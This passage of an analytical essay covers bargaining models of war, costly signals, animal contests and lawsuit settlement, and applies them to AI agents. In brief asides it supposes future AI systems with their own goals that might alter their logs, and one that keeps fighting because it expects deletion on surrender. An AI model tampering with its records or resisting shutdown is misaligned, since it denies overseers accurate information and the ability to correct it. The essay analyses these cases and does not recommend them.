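A dataset of wars also leaves out the wars that never began. In the running example, it would contain only cases in which A was confident enough to gamble on the low offer. It also excludes most disputes that ended after a little force. By Ramos-Mercado's figures, about 20 percent of the disputes in which someone used force became wars before 1914, and about 5 percent have since then. Some of the others may be the best examples of learning by fighting, in which one side learned what it needed to know from a border clash and both went home. Others may have ended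 because neither side cared much. Someone who studies only wars can't tell how often a small amount of fighting settles a dispute, and will tend to find the cases in which learning was slow or was not the problem.

### What a decisive test would need

The theory makes a more exact prediction than the existing tests can examine. Let p_A be A's private estimate of its own chance of winning a war to the finish, and p_B be B's private estimate of its own chance. If they agreed, the two would add up to 1. The amount by which they exceed 1 measures how much the sides disagree, and a settlement that both prefer to fighting exists only if

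p_A + p_B − 1 ≤ c + d,

where c and d are the costs that each still expects from the war, as shares of the prize. In the running example's version of Blainey's situation, the excess was 0.36 and the costs were only 0.2. Fighting should bring the left side down. If the learning account is right, wars should rarely end while it is larger than the right side, and should often end soon after it becomes smaller.

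This comparison also partly separates learning from changes in position. If a battle improves B's position and both sides recognise by how much, p_B rises and p_A falls by about the same amount, so the excess hardly changes. The excess falls substantially when the battle corrects somebody's mistake. The separation is imperfect because a war that is nearly over leaves less room for disagreement. The comparison also wouldn't help if both sides had drawn every inference correctly from the beginning. A can then gamble and fight without any excess, and the researcher would need to know A's whole belief about B's type and the offers A made.

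A researcher would therefore need each side's private estimates before and after every battle, all its offers, and the costs it expected. The sample would have to include disputes that ended without fighting. Even then, it would be hard to know what caused what unless some of the news arrived by chance. The ideal experiment would report the result of a battle to some pairs of opponents and withhold it from others in the same position, or move the front without a battle, but no one can do this with real wars.

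In a simulated conflict where AI agents negotiate and fight on someone's behalf, a researcher could stop after a battle, copy everything, and continue once with news of the battle and once without it. This would separate the effect of information from the effect of lost troops. The logs would include disputes that ended before any fighting. A researcher could also make one agent secretly obstinate, or let both agents make binding promises, and see which change shortens the fighting. Min had to infer sincerity from vocabulary, but a researcher could compare what each agent said in negotiations with the instructions it was following.

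An agent's beliefs are again hard to measure. Its log may contain an estimate of its chances that plays no part in its decisions, and asking for the estimate may change what it does next. Researchers could check the estimate by letting the agent bet on the next battle, with stakes it would prefer to keep, and seeing whether the bets match both the estimate and the agent's offers. Two copies of the same system may also begin with the same beliefs and reason in the same way. Fey and Ramsay's theorem suggests that mutual optimism would then be rare, so a finding that such agents settle quickly might not apply to agents built by rival states, let alone to human governments. Agents also bear no real losses in a simulation unless the researcher finds something they are reluctant to lose.

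Logs from real conflicts would avoid that last problem but would be harder to get. A state whose systems bargained during a war would have good reason to classify the records, since they would show an enemy exactly how those systems made their offers. Future systems fighting for goals of their own would have the same reason for secrecy, and might be able to alter their logs. Researchers would need copies that neither side could edit, probably kept by a third party starting before the conflict. Both sides would have to agree to this while they still expected to gain from secrecy.

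## Limited force as a signal during a conflict

In some of the many disputes that stop short of war, one side (B) may have used a little force to show the other (A) what a war would be like. B may do something that requires sacrifices only a strong or determined side would make, so that A learns from B's decision to act. Or B may attempt something a weak side would probably fail to do, so that A learns from the result. Most raids do a bit of both, but the two methods succeed under different conditions.

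### What a signal has to cost

In the running example, B expects 60 from war if it is strong and 20 if it is weak. Suppose that once A is sure of B's type, the two settle at the midpoint of the bargaining range, which gives a strong B 70 and a weak B 30. Before they settle, B can carry out a limited act. A concludes that B is strong if it does so and weak if it doesn't.

A weak B that copies the act gets 70 instead of 30, a gain of 40. A strong B gains only 10, because if it doesn't act, it can refuse A's offer of 30 and fight for 60. The signal therefore works only if the act takes more than 40 from a weak B and less than 10 from a strong B. If such an act exists, both sides benefit. A gets 30 instead of the 20 it would expect from fighting a strong B, and B gives up less than 10 to avoid a war that would have destroyed 20.

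An act can't work as a signal if both types lose the same amount by it. A strong B would accept a loss of at most 10 to persuade A, and a weak B would accept up to 40, so a weak B's loss from the act has to be more than four times a strong B's. Ordinary fighting in the running example doesn't produce that large a difference. Suppose a raid succeeds with probability 0.7 if B is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, and B loses something only if the raid fails. A weak B's expected loss is then 7/3 times a strong B's. The loss from a failed raid would have to exceed 57 to deter a weak B, but a strong B wouldn't raid if that loss exceeded 33.

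A costly act is better at showing that B can bear losses than at showing that B would win. In the earlier example about resolve, each side wins half the time, and war costs a resolute B 10 and a reluctant B 30. The midpoint settlement gives a resolute B 50 and a reluctant B 40, so either type gains 10 by convincing A that it is resolute. If a reluctant B also minds the losses from a raid three times as much, a raid that costs a resolute B 5 costs a reluctant B 15. Only the resolute type would launch it, because the reluctant type would lose more than it gained.

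### Sunk costs and tied hands

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can sink costs by spending resources now, whatever happens later. Or they can tie their hands by arranging to be punished later only if they fail to carry out a threat. The usual example is a public vow that voters would punish a leader for breaking. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, so those who send one always respond if challenged. They do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying their hands carries a greater risk of war.

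The running example shows where that risk comes from. Suppose B publicly vows to fight rather than accept less than 60, and breaking the vow would reduce its payoff by 15. A weak B that has made the vow will fight if A refuses, because war is worth 20 to it and backing down to a settlement of 30 is now worth only 15. The weak B gains 40 if A gives in and loses 10 if A refuses, so the vow is worth making if A gives in more than one time in five. To discourage weak Bs, A would have to refuse at least four times in five, which would also mean fighting most of the strong ones. But if only strong Bs made the vow, A would have no reason to refuse. So some weak Bs will make it, and some of them will end up in wars they expected to lose.

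The two kinds of signal are hard to separate. Slantchev (2005) points out in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilising an army costs money whether or not there is a war, but also makes victory more likely, which makes fighting more attractive than before relative to backing down. In his model, each side chooses how much to mobilise, and its chance of winning depends on its share of the total. Unlike in Fearon's models, bluffing is possible, and peace may involve larger forces than war does.

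When B mobilises, it gives A evidence about itself and also changes what it can expect from war. If a weak B raises its chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.5, it expects 40 from war instead of 20, once it has paid for the troops. A then has to offer more even if it knows exactly what B is doing. Slantchev also describes how a side that is unsure of its opponent may mobilise enough to commit itself to standing firm but not enough to make the opponent back down. Both sides then prefer war to giving in.

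Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, tested in experiments how large a signal has to be before anyone believes it. He added two kinds of cost to Fearon's sunk costs and tied hands. Installment costs fall due in the future whatever the signaller does, like the upkeep of a nuclear base in an allied country. Reducible costs come first, but the signaller can recover some of them by following through. A government that builds bomb shelters, for example, recovers part of their cost if there is a war. In Quek's experiments, reducible costs made a threat more credible even when they were low, while the other three kinds did so only when they were high. If governments judge signals in the same way, a small and restrained strike may persuade nobody, and B will be tempted to make it bigger.

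### Tests that a weak side would fail

Slantchev cites the political scientist Robert Jervis, who distinguished signals from indices in 1970. An index is evidence that a side can't manipulate or would lose too much by manipulating. Limited force can serve as an index if strong and weak sides would perform very differently.

Suppose a strong B could hit a small, distant target nine times in ten, and a weak B only one time in ten. If A starts at even odds, one hit lowers its belief that B is weak to 10 percent. Two victories by B in the running example's battles would lower it only to about 16 percent. A could learn more from the strike than from both battles even if the strike killed nobody, because its value as evidence depends on how much the two types' chances of success differ, not on the damage.

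However, the test has to measure something that would matter in the war. Accuracy against one target does not show that B could supply an army for a year. B also chooses what to demonstrate, and a weak B will choose the one thing it does well. A should therefore give more weight to a test that A chose.

A raid's result can also make it a credible signal when the losses from raiding alone would not. Suppose A offers 70 only after a successful raid, and 30 otherwise. A weak B has a 0.3 chance of gaining 40, worth 12 on average, while a strong B has a 0.7 chance of gaining 10, worth 7. If B loses 20 when a raid fails, the expected loss is 14 for a weak B, which therefore doesn't raid, and 6 for a strong B, which does.

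But A has a reason to abandon this rule. If only strong Bs launch raids, A knows that a B whose raid failed was strong and unlucky, and should offer it 70 too. Weak Bs would then start raiding. The rule holds only if A can commit to it in advance. Otherwise, some weak Bs have to raid as well, so that a failed raid remains evidence of weakness. Even with a binding rule, three in ten strong Bs would fail in their raids, receive an offer of 30 and go to war.

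### Contests between animals

The sequential assessment game, published by Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar in 1983, models how rival animals test each other before fighting seriously. Each exchange of pushes or displays gives both animals an imprecise estimate of which is the better fighter, and an animal that becomes sufficiently sure it would lose gives up. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, compare this to estimating an average from repeated samples. By ordinary statistics, rivals that differ half as much in ability need about four times as many exchanges to identify the stronger one with the same confidence, so contests between closely matched animals last longest.

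Biologists compared a version of the model with several kinds of behaviour to fights between males of a cichlid fish, *Nannacara anomala*. As predicted, the fights came in phases. The males began with displays that took little effort and revealed little, moving on to more demanding and more informative behaviour only if they were similar in fighting ability. Red deer stags likewise roar at each other, then walk in parallel, and only then lock antlers. Fights in some other species have no clear phases.

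Leimar and McNamara report less agreement about whether animals can signal how much they want to win. A half-hearted rival could imitate a determined one, which should make such displays uninformative. But Enquist argued that imitation is risky, because a truly determined opponent may attack the imitator.

It is also uncertain whether the animals are assessing each other. Researchers used to treat shorter fights between unequal rivals as proof that they were. According to *The Association Between Play Fighting and Information Gathering during Subsequent Contests*, a study of domestic pigs, the biologists Taylor and Elwood showed that the same pattern can appear when each animal considers only its own strength. A very weak animal tires and ends the fight early, though neither has learned anything about the other. Taylor and Elwood recommend comparing the length of fights with the winner's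 strength and the loser's strength separately. Students of war also have trouble telling whether a war ended because the two sides learned about each other or because one was exhausted.

Some animals skip the assessment and fight to the death. Newly emerged honeybee queens do this because only one can inherit the colony, and male fig wasps fight dangerously over the females in their fig. Leimar and McNamara conclude that animals fight this way when a loser is unlikely to reproduce later, because the weaker one then gains little by withdrawing.

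The same condition limits what a demonstration of force can achieve between people and a future AI system with its own goals. If the system expects its opponents to delete it once it surrenders, proof that it is weaker gives it no reason to stop fighting. For systems that fight on behalf of a state, what matters instead is what the state would have left after conceding.

### Limited war and the risk of a larger one

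A test of strength is less useful between two countries that can destroy each other with nuclear weapons. Schelling argued in the 1960s that limited war between them works mainly by creating a shared risk of nuclear war. Neither side would choose a nuclear exchange, but any fighting might get out of control, and the danger grows the longer it lasts. A side that keeps fighting signals that it is willing to bear that danger.

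On this account, conventional military power matters very little. Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) gives it more of a role by modeling a trade-off that leaders have faced in some real crises. Sending a larger force improves the chance of winning locally but also raises the risk of escalation.

Suppose a larger force would be worth an extra 30 to A on the battlefield. If B resists, however, the larger force also raises the risk of a nuclear exchange by nine percentage points, and A counts such an exchange as a loss of 1,000. If B is certain to resist, the expected loss from the extra risk is 90, so A should send the smaller force. If B has only a one in four chance of resisting, the expected loss is about 23, so A should send the larger one. Powell finds more generally that the challenger uses less military power when the defender is more likely to be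 the more resolute side.

A small attack by one side, A, is hard for the other side, B, to interpret. A may have sent few troops because it has few to send, or because it respects B's resolve and wants to avoid a catastrophe. If B mistakes restraint for weakness, it may stand firm against an opponent that still has most of its strength in reserve.

Powell's model also formalises the stability-instability paradox. When additional force raises the risk of escalation more steeply, very violent conflicts become less likely, but less violent ones become more likely. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* builds on Schelling and Powell to model states fighting a conventional war over an asset that could accidentally escalate to a nuclear exchange.

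*Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a threat of limited conventional success can itself coerce a nuclear-armed opponent, whereas other scholars treat conventional forces in a nuclear crisis as tripwires, whose purpose is to make escalation more likely. The argument requires, among other things, that the challenger have an option that would achieve its military purpose without crossing the thresholds it wants to respect. A successful limited operation of this kind would also show that the challenger could do what it had threatened.

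### When a demonstration looks like an attack

After a limited strike by B, A has to guess what B will do next. Suppose A and B are equally strong and are fighting over a prize worth 100, war costs each of them 15, and whoever launches the first large attack wins with probability 0.6. Attacking first is then worth 45 to A, and being attacked first is worth 25. If neither launches a large attack, A can expect an even split of 50. A therefore does better to attack if it thinks the chance that B is about to launch a large attack is above one in five. This means A could attack even if it thought there was a 75 percent chance that B was only sending a signal.

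The danger grows with the advantage of striking first, and allies may disagree about whether to accept the risk. According to declassified records in the National Security Archive's *Crises, Alerts, and DEFCONS, 1961-1976* (2021), the United States and its European allies could not agree on whether it would be wise to use nuclear weapons to signal resolve in a serious crisis over West Berlin.

Automated warning systems may also misinterpret a limited attack. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two war games that the Washington think tank ran in 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' national security experience. The players advised Green State in its dispute with Purple State, a nuclear rival. One group knew how much AI Purple State used, and the other did not. In the second round, Purple fired about forty cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base belonging to Green's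 ally and announced that the attack was limited. In the third round, it attacked Green's own satellites, early-warning radars and airfields.

The organisers had scripted this escalation, so the games can't show how often a limited strike leads to a large one, but they do show what experienced officials worry about. Players in the group that knew about Purple's AI wanted to send more surveillance forces to the region, but recognised that Purple's automated systems might be unable to tell a show of resolve from deliberate escalation. But according to CSIS, a system trained on past events should be slow to predict war when a rival steps up its surveillance, because wars are rare.

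This seems reasonable for surveillance flights, which are common, but less so for a missile strike, which has far fewer harmless precedents. CSIS also found that knowing about Purple's AI made no statistically significant difference to the players' choices in the first round, though with 29 players only a large difference would probably have shown up. In discussion, the players who did not know about the AI said they wanted both sides to understand each other's capabilities.

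B can reduce the danger by demonstrating its strength somewhere that gives it no military advantage. Slantchev suggests that exercises far from the potential war zone may come closest to a pure sunk cost. In the running example, though, a pure sunk cost can't distinguish a strong B from a weak one. A difficult test far from the front still can, because A learns from whether B succeeds, even if B gains nothing by it. When the uncertainty is about strength, a test at a distance is therefore safer than a costly move near the enemy.

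### Showing a weapon can use it up

Some kinds of strength are lost once the opponent sees them. If a flaw in A's software lets B shut down A's communications, B can use the flaw only until A repairs it, and using it once may let A find it. Fearon described the same problem with military plans in his account of Japan before the war of 1904.

Suppose a strong B in the running example owes part of its 0.7 chance of winning to such a flaw. If B demonstrates the attack, A believes it and repairs the flaw, and B's chance of winning falls to 0.5. The midpoint of the new bargaining range is then 50, so B would do better to keep the secret and fight for 60. Because war costs each side 10, the midpoint is always 100 times B's chance of winning, and a demonstration is worth making only if that chance stays above 0.6. If revealing the flaw would lower B's chance by more than 10 percentage points, B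 will keep the secret and go to war, and A will learn of the flaw only after the fighting starts.

B may be able to give up part of its advantage to prove that it has the rest. Suppose a strong B knows of ten flaws in A's defences and a weak B knows of only one. A strong B can prove that it is strong by using two, which leaves it with eight. This works only if the two attacks don't help A find the others. B could also offer to break into a practice system that A has built, which would show B's skill without using up a flaw in A's real defences. Or it could show the flaws to a third party that both sides trust, though the third party would then have to keep them secret.

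This problem is likely to be worse for AI agents than for armies, whether the agents act for a state or for themselves. A tank division keeps most of its strength after an opponent has seen it on parade. But if an agent's strength consists mainly of software attacks and strategies that nobody expects, much of the evidence that would convince an opponent would also help it prepare. Showing determination by accepting losses is also harder for agents that can copy themselves. An army that loses a thousand soldiers has clearly lost something it values, but A may not know how much an agent minds losing a thousand copies, so it can't tell whether a less determined agent would have done the same.

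### Showing restraint instead of strength

A powerful state may also need to prove that it will not use its strength. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a United States that is on course to acquire powerful AI first. Rivals might fear that this would give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way by every kind of power, indefinitely. A rival that expects the United States to use this advantage to threaten its survival may attack first. Patell and Guest stress that such an advantage may not be technically possible, but the fear of one could be enough to start a war.

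They adapt Fearon's signalling models to this case, with a state that is secretly either restrained or aggressive. Suppose that using the advantage against a rival is worth 100 to an aggressive state and nothing to a restrained one, and that either would lose 30 in a preventive war. A restrained state would give up as much as 30 to reassure the rival and avoid the war. An aggressive state would give up as much as 130, because it would also gain the chance to dominate the rival later. No sunk cost can therefore show which type a state is, because the aggressive state has more to gain from looking harmless. The same is true of a weak B that wants to look strong, and installment costs fail for the same reason.

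Tied hands can work if the state would lose more than 100 by using its advantage against the rival, because even an aggressive state would then refrain. Both types would accept this penalty, so accepting it usually would not reveal the state's type, but the rival would not need to know it. The commitment would reveal the type only in special cases, for instance if an aggressive state feared losing its lead so much that it would rather fight at once than leave its advantage unused.

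A penalty that large is hard to arrange. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a state that dominates the world has less to fear from what others think of it. Sums that look enormous now could be trivial after years of AI-driven growth. Governments also change, so a rival that trusts the current government still has to consider the next one. Patell and Guest call these the power shift and type shift problems.

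Their more speculative proposals rely on physical constraints instead of reputation. The United States could keep a large number of AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its commitment. An aggressive state might try to take its chips back by force, but it would have to do so while attacking its rival. Another proposal is to build weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. These would have to make up a large enough part of the arsenal to matter, and it would have to be impossible for either side to trick them about whether an attack had taken place. Patell and Guest think a simpler limit, such as a weapon that stops working inside a rival's territory, would be easier to verify.

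Secrecy is a problem here too. To be sure that the United States had no dangerous AI systems, a rival would have to inspect the known systems and rule out hidden ones, but American developers would want to protect the details of how they built theirs. Even a sincere gesture can reveal too much. Tighter oversight of secret weapons programmes that use AI might reassure a rival, but it could also suggest that new weapons were on the way.

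Patell and Guest are more hopeful about reassurance while rivals are uncertain whether the United States will gain a decisive advantage. Suppose a rival would lose 30 from a preventive war and 100 from American domination, so it attacks if it thinks the chance of domination is above 30 percent. If it sees a 35 percent chance that the United States will ever gain a decisive advantage, it attacks only if it is more than 86 percent sure that the United States would abuse that advantage. Modest reassurance could then be enough to prevent an attack. If the rival becomes certain that the advantage is coming, it attacks whenever it thinks the chance of abuse is above 30 percent. The measures available today are therefore most likely to work while powerful AI still looks uncertain, and rivals will demand more as the technology improves.

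## Lawsuits that settle before trial as a model for disputes between AI agents

If the parties to a lawsuit can't settle, a court examines the evidence and imposes a result, and both sides pay lawyers. A state trying to prove its strength or restraint has no court to judge its evidence. Since the 1970s, economists have studied why some lawsuits settle and others don't. Their models closely resemble the bargaining model of war, with a trial in place of fighting. The models apply most directly to AI agents that negotiate for firms. It is less clear how well they apply to agents that could fight, whether for a state or for their own goals.

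### When the estimates are too far apart

William Landes, Richard Posner and J. P. Gould worked out the basic condition for a trial. In the notation of Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, and leaving out the cost of settling, the parties go to trial if

P_p J − C_p > P_d J + C_d.

Here J is the amount at stake, P_p and P_d are the plaintiff's and defendant's estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning, and C_p and C_d are their trial costs. The left side is the least the plaintiff will accept, and the right side is the most the defendant will pay.

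Suppose the stake is 100 and a trial costs each side 10. If the plaintiff thinks it has a 0.7 chance of winning and the defendant thinks the plaintiff's chance is 0.4, the plaintiff won't take less than 60 and the defendant won't pay more than 50, so they go to trial. If both put the chance at 0.55, any payment between 45 and 65 is better for both than a trial. Two sides can't settle when the plaintiff's estimate exceeds the defendant's by more than 0.2, which is their combined costs as a share of the stake. The same condition holds in Blainey's account of war, in which the two sides rate their own chances too highly for any split to satisfy both.

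Parties this far apart must go to trial. Klerman and Lee are less sure that parties will settle whenever some payment would suit both. The war example gives a reason for doubt, since A sometimes gambled on a low offer even though both sides could see a split they preferred to war. The condition also doesn't explain why the parties' estimates differ.

### When one side knows more about the case

*Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information* (Bebchuk, 1984) attributes the failure to settle to private information. In Bebchuk's model, as described in *Settlement and Trial* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2014), the defendant knows how likely the court is to find it liable, and the plaintiff doesn't. The plaintiff makes one demand, and the defendant either pays or goes to trial, where the court learns the truth.

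Suppose the plaintiff thinks its chance of winning could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. If it demands 90, a defendant that is at least 80 percent likely to lose will pay, because a trial would cost it 90 or more on average. The other defendants refuse, so 80 percent of disputes go to trial. A demand of 90 is still the plaintiff's best, for the same reason that a very low offer was A's best in Fey's model of war.

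A defendant that is sure to lose benefits from the plaintiff's ignorance, because it pays 90 when a plaintiff that knew this would have demanded 110, but a defendant with a good case gains nothing and pays for a trial.

If there are only two types, the rule for when to gamble is short. *Procedural law and economics* (2012) gives it for a defendant that makes an offer to a plaintiff with either high damages d_H or low damages d_L, where k_P and k_D are the trial costs. The defendant makes the low offer if the probability of low damages is greater than

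(k_P + k_D) / (d_H − d_L + k_P + k_D).

With damages 40 apart and costs of 10 each, this is one third, the threshold at which A started gambling in the running example.

In *Settlement, Litigation, and the Allocation of Litigation Costs* (Reinganum and Wilde, 1986), the informed side makes the proposal. The plaintiff knows its damages and makes a demand, and the defendant infers the damages from it. The demand can signal the damages only if the defendant rejects high demands more often than low ones.

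Suppose damages are either 30 or 70, the defendant is sure to lose, and a trial costs each side 10. A plaintiff with low damages demands 40, and the defendant pays. A plaintiff with high damages demands 80. If the defendant always paid 80, every plaintiff would demand it, so the defendant refuses that demand two times in three and goes to trial. A plaintiff with low damages gets only 20 from a trial, so one who demanded 80 would average (80 + 20 + 20)/3, or 40, and gain nothing by lying. A plaintiff with high damages gets about 67 on average, compared with 80 if the defendant could see the damages directly. In this model, private information therefore hurts a plaintiff with a strong claim.

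Reinganum and Wilde also show that the rule for who pays the costs need not change how often cases go to trial. In the example, if the loser had to pay both sides' costs, the two demands would rise to 50 and 90, and the defendant would still refuse the higher one two times in three. The result assumes that both parties agree on how likely the plaintiff is to win, though not on how much, and that the plaintiff keeps the whole settlement.

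### Waiting until the courthouse steps

These models have one proposal and then a trial. Spier's *The Dynamics of Pretrial Negotiation* (1992) lets the bargaining continue up to the trial date. Many cases in her model settle just before the trial, and many others go to court. If each period of bargaining also has a fixed cost, settlements follow the same U-shape over time as in Fearon and Jin's model of war. Both patterns remain as the time between offers shrinks to zero. AI agents that can exchange offers every second would therefore not necessarily settle earlier than lawyers exchanging letters.

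One reason is that waiting wastes little in a lawsuit. *Procedural law and economics* points out that if both sides discount the future at the same rate, the plaintiff's loss from late payment equals the defendant's gain. At 5 percent interest, paying 100 a year late costs the plaintiff about 5 and saves the defendant the same amount. Settling also spares both sides the large cost of a trial, even if they settle on the last day before it begins. Waiting is more wasteful in a war because every round of fighting destroys something.

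Lawsuits also have Fearon and Jin's used-car problem. The defendant's secret affects what the plaintiff would win in court, so a plaintiff that accepts a small sum may be giving up a case it would have taken to trial had it known the secret.

The prospect of news can also delay a settlement. In *Pretrial Negotiations Under Optimism*, Vasserman and Yildiz (2018) model parties who are both too optimistic about how the judge will rule and know that public information about the case may arrive before the trial. The parties settle as soon as the information arrives. Before it arrives, they may settle at once, settle later, or not settle.

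Suppose a plaintiff sues for 100 and puts its chance of winning at 0.6, while the defendant puts that chance at 0.5. If a trial would cost each side 10, any payment between 50 and 60 suits both. Now suppose both learn that they will find out next week, for free, how the judge would rule. They would then settle for 100 or for nothing, depending on the ruling. The plaintiff expects to get 60 by waiting and the defendant expects to pay 50, so neither will offer terms today that the other would take. They lose little by waiting if the news comes on time, but if it doesn't, they may have missed a good chance to settle.

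### Which disputes reach a courtroom

Priest and Klein's *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) is about which cases remain after the others settle. Klerman and Lee explain the model by placing every dispute on a line. In an accident case, the position might represent how careless the defendant was, and the plaintiff wins if it is past the legal threshold for negligence. Both parties know the threshold, but each estimates the case's position with some error.

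The same disagreement about the facts leads to a trial only when the case is close. Suppose the plaintiff's estimate falls exactly on the legal standard and the defendant's falls one standard deviation short of it. The plaintiff then puts its chance of winning at 50 percent, and the defendant puts it at 16 percent. At the costs used above, that 34-point gap leads to a trial. If their estimates instead fall two and three standard deviations short, the chances are 2.2 and 0.1 percent, and the two sides settle.

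If both sides have the same amount at stake, then as their estimates become more accurate, the cases that still reach trial are increasingly those close to the legal standard, and the share that plaintiffs win approaches half whatever the law is. If one side has private information, the prediction is instead that the better-informed side tends to win. In an example from Bebchuk's model, where the defendant is better informed, plaintiffs would win half of all disputes if every dispute went to trial, but they win only 40 percent of the ones that do.

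Most studies have not found a win rate of 50 percent. Joel Waldfogel's study came closest to supporting Priest and Klein. He found rates near 50 percent where about a tenth of cases went to trial, and rates far from 50 percent where more did. But a different rate doesn't refute the theory, because defendants often have more to lose than plaintiffs have to gain. A doctor who loses a malpractice case, for instance, may also lose patients.

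Klerman and Lee find better support for the more basic claim that tried cases are not a random sample. In the best test they know of, David Studdert and Michelle Mello had experts review malpractice claim files, including those that had settled. Claims went to trial 10 percent of the time when a doctor had made an error and 23 percent of the time when no doctor had. A study of New York lawsuits, by contrast, found almost no difference between the average value of a settlement and the expected value of a trial.

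Many lawsuits also end with neither a trial nor a settlement, because judges decide them on motions. Priest and Klein worked from evidence that about 1 percent of American cases went to trial, and they inferred that the other 99 percent settled. According to Klerman and Lee, the American settlement rate is closer to two thirds, and in other countries it is often a fifth or less. Much of what looks like successful bargaining is therefore a court ruling early and cheaply, and countries at war have no similar way to end a dispute.

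Klerman and Lee also correct Priest and Klein's measure of costs, which was the one-third share of winnings that American plaintiffs' lawyers commonly take. A client who pays a third of a settlement and a third of an award saves nothing on lawyers by settling. Only the part of a dispute's cost that settling avoids creates room for a settlement. If an AI agent's fee were the same whether or not it reached a deal, the fee would give its owner no reason to prefer a deal.

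### Getting the court's information without the trial

If trials happen because one side knows more, a court can address the cause by making that side hand over its documents and answer questions under oath, which lawyers call discovery. In the example of Bebchuk's model, discovery narrows the range of values the plaintiff has to consider.

| What the plaintiff knows about its chance of winning | Its best demand | Disputes that go to trial |
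|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | 90 | 80% |
| Between 0.3 and 0.7 | 60 | 50% |
| Between 0.4 and 0.6 | 50 | None |

Discovery doesn't have to reveal everything for a case to settle. Once the remaining uncertainty is worth no more than the two sides' combined trial costs, the plaintiff does best to make a demand that even a defendant with the strongest case would accept.

Daughety and Reinganum describe a model by Joel Sobel in which discovery always makes a trial less likely, always helps the plaintiff and always hurts the defendant who has to disclose. In the example, a defendant that is certain to lose pays 90 if the plaintiff knows nothing. If documents show that the plaintiff's chance of winning is above 0.9, the plaintiff demands 100. Such a defendant would never agree to discovery, so somebody has to compel it.

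Discovery can also make early settlement harder. In a model by Schrag, discovery gives new evidence to the side that requests it. A negligent defendant behaves like a careful one in early talks, because revealing its negligence would make the plaintiff search harder. The plaintiff avoids early demands that would separate careful defendants from negligent ones, because it would then have no reason to keep searching. Schrag finds that a judge who limits the plaintiff's discovery makes early settlement more likely, while limiting the defendant's makes it less likely.

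A plaintiff can ask for a preliminary injunction, which stops the defendant's conduct until the trial, and the judge's ruling may also show how strong the case is. Compared with uninformative rulings, informative ones make settlement more likely overall in a model by Jeitschko and Kim, though only a refusal raises the chance of settlement and a grant lowers it. Fey found a similar asymmetry in war, where a battle can make peace less likely even when one side learns something true from it.

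Several other procedures give the parties a preview of the verdict. In a mini-trial, lawyers present a short version of the case to executives from both companies, who then negotiate. In a summary jury trial, they present it to jurors, whose verdict is only advisory. An arbitrator is a private judge whose decision is binding if the parties have agreed to that. All of these show how an outsider reacts to the evidence, but they don't reveal evidence that one side is hiding, so they should work better when the dispute comes from optimism than when it comes from private information.

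Even when optimism is what prevents a settlement, one advisory verdict may not help much. Suppose the plaintiff starts out as if it had seen plaintiffs win seven of ten similar cases, and the defendant as if it had seen them win four of ten. One advisory verdict for the plaintiff raises their estimates to 8 in 11 and 5 in 11. The gap between them falls from 30 points to 27, but with costs of 10 each, it must be no more than 20 for them to settle. Narrowing it that far takes five advisory verdicts, whichever side they favor.

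Preparing for the preview can even make settlement less likely. If each side has already spent half of its trial budget on preparation, going to trial costs only another 5 each, and the gap would have to fall to 10 points before they would settle. This may help explain why a RAND study of six American federal courts in the 1990s found no strong statistical evidence that mediation or early neutral evaluation, in which an experienced lawyer gives both sides an opinion of the case, shortened cases or reduced their cost.

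High-low agreements keep the trial but limit how much it can award. The parties might agree that the plaintiff will receive at least 30 and at most 70 whatever the verdict is. If the plaintiff puts its chance of winning at 0.7 and the defendant puts it at 0.4, this lowers what the plaintiff expects from a trial from 60 to 48 and raises what the defendant expects to pay from 50 to 56. Two confident parties that cared only about their average outcome would therefore refuse the agreement. It suits confident parties that couldn't afford the worst outcome, and it may appeal to them when a full settlement doesn't.

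### AI arbitrators and predicted verdicts

The American Arbitration Association began offering an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes that the parties submit on documents alone. A human arbitrator reviews the draft award before it becomes final. Such a system makes a hearing cheaper. If the parties could consult one before filing a claim, it would also give them a forecast of the award.

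A forecast's effect depends on who sees it and which documents it uses. If both parties trust the same program and give it the same documents, they get the same estimate, and the optimism in Landes, Posner and Gould's condition disappears. But a program given only the shared documents can't reveal what the defendant is hiding.

A private forecast can do harm by sending to trial disputes that would otherwise settle. Suppose neither side knows anything about its chances beyond an even guess. The plaintiff demands 60, which is what a trial would cost the defendant on average, and the defendant pays. Now suppose the defendant runs its own files through an accurate program and learns its true chance, and the plaintiff knows that it has done so. The plaintiff then demands 90, as in the first row of the table, and 80 percent of such disputes go to trial.

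If the arbitrator is a program that the parties can copy, each can run it on its own arguments before the hearing. Both could then predict the award and settle for it. But each could also test thousands of versions of its argument and submit the one that scores best, so the award would partly depend on how much computing each side had used.

### What commercial agents keep and armed agents lack

A company that uses AI agents to make deals remains subject to the courts. If an agent agrees to a settlement on the company's behalf, a court can usually enforce it, so the ratchet effect that prolongs wars in Fearon's model does not arise. The court can also order the company to produce the agent's logs. In some ways, evidence about an agent is easier to get than evidence about an employee, since the agent's instructions exist in writing.

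An agent's goals may differ from its owner's, however. Daughety and Reinganum discuss a similar problem that arises when lawyers work for a share of the winnings but pay all the costs of a trial. In a model by Watts, such a lawyer demands less and settles more often than the client would like. An agent whose developers rewarded it for closing deals might do the same.

Cheap AI lawyers would probably lead to more trials. In the example of Bebchuk's model, cutting the cost of a trial from 10 to 2 for each side would raise the share of disputes that go to court from 80 to 96 percent. But the average loss per dispute would fall from 16 to about 4, because each trial would waste much less. More frequent open conflict could therefore be an improvement for commercial agents.

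Legal settlement works less well as a model for disputes between states. A government's agents can negotiate as skilfully as a company's, but no court can reliably force a powerful government to keep a bargain or open its archives. Future AI systems with their own goals might not answer to any court. Secrecy is also harder to interpret outside court. If a company refuses to produce a document, a judge may assume that the document would hurt its case. An armed agent may have a good reason to keep its plans secret, as Japan did before attacking Russia in 1904, so its opponent can't assume that it is hiding a weakness.

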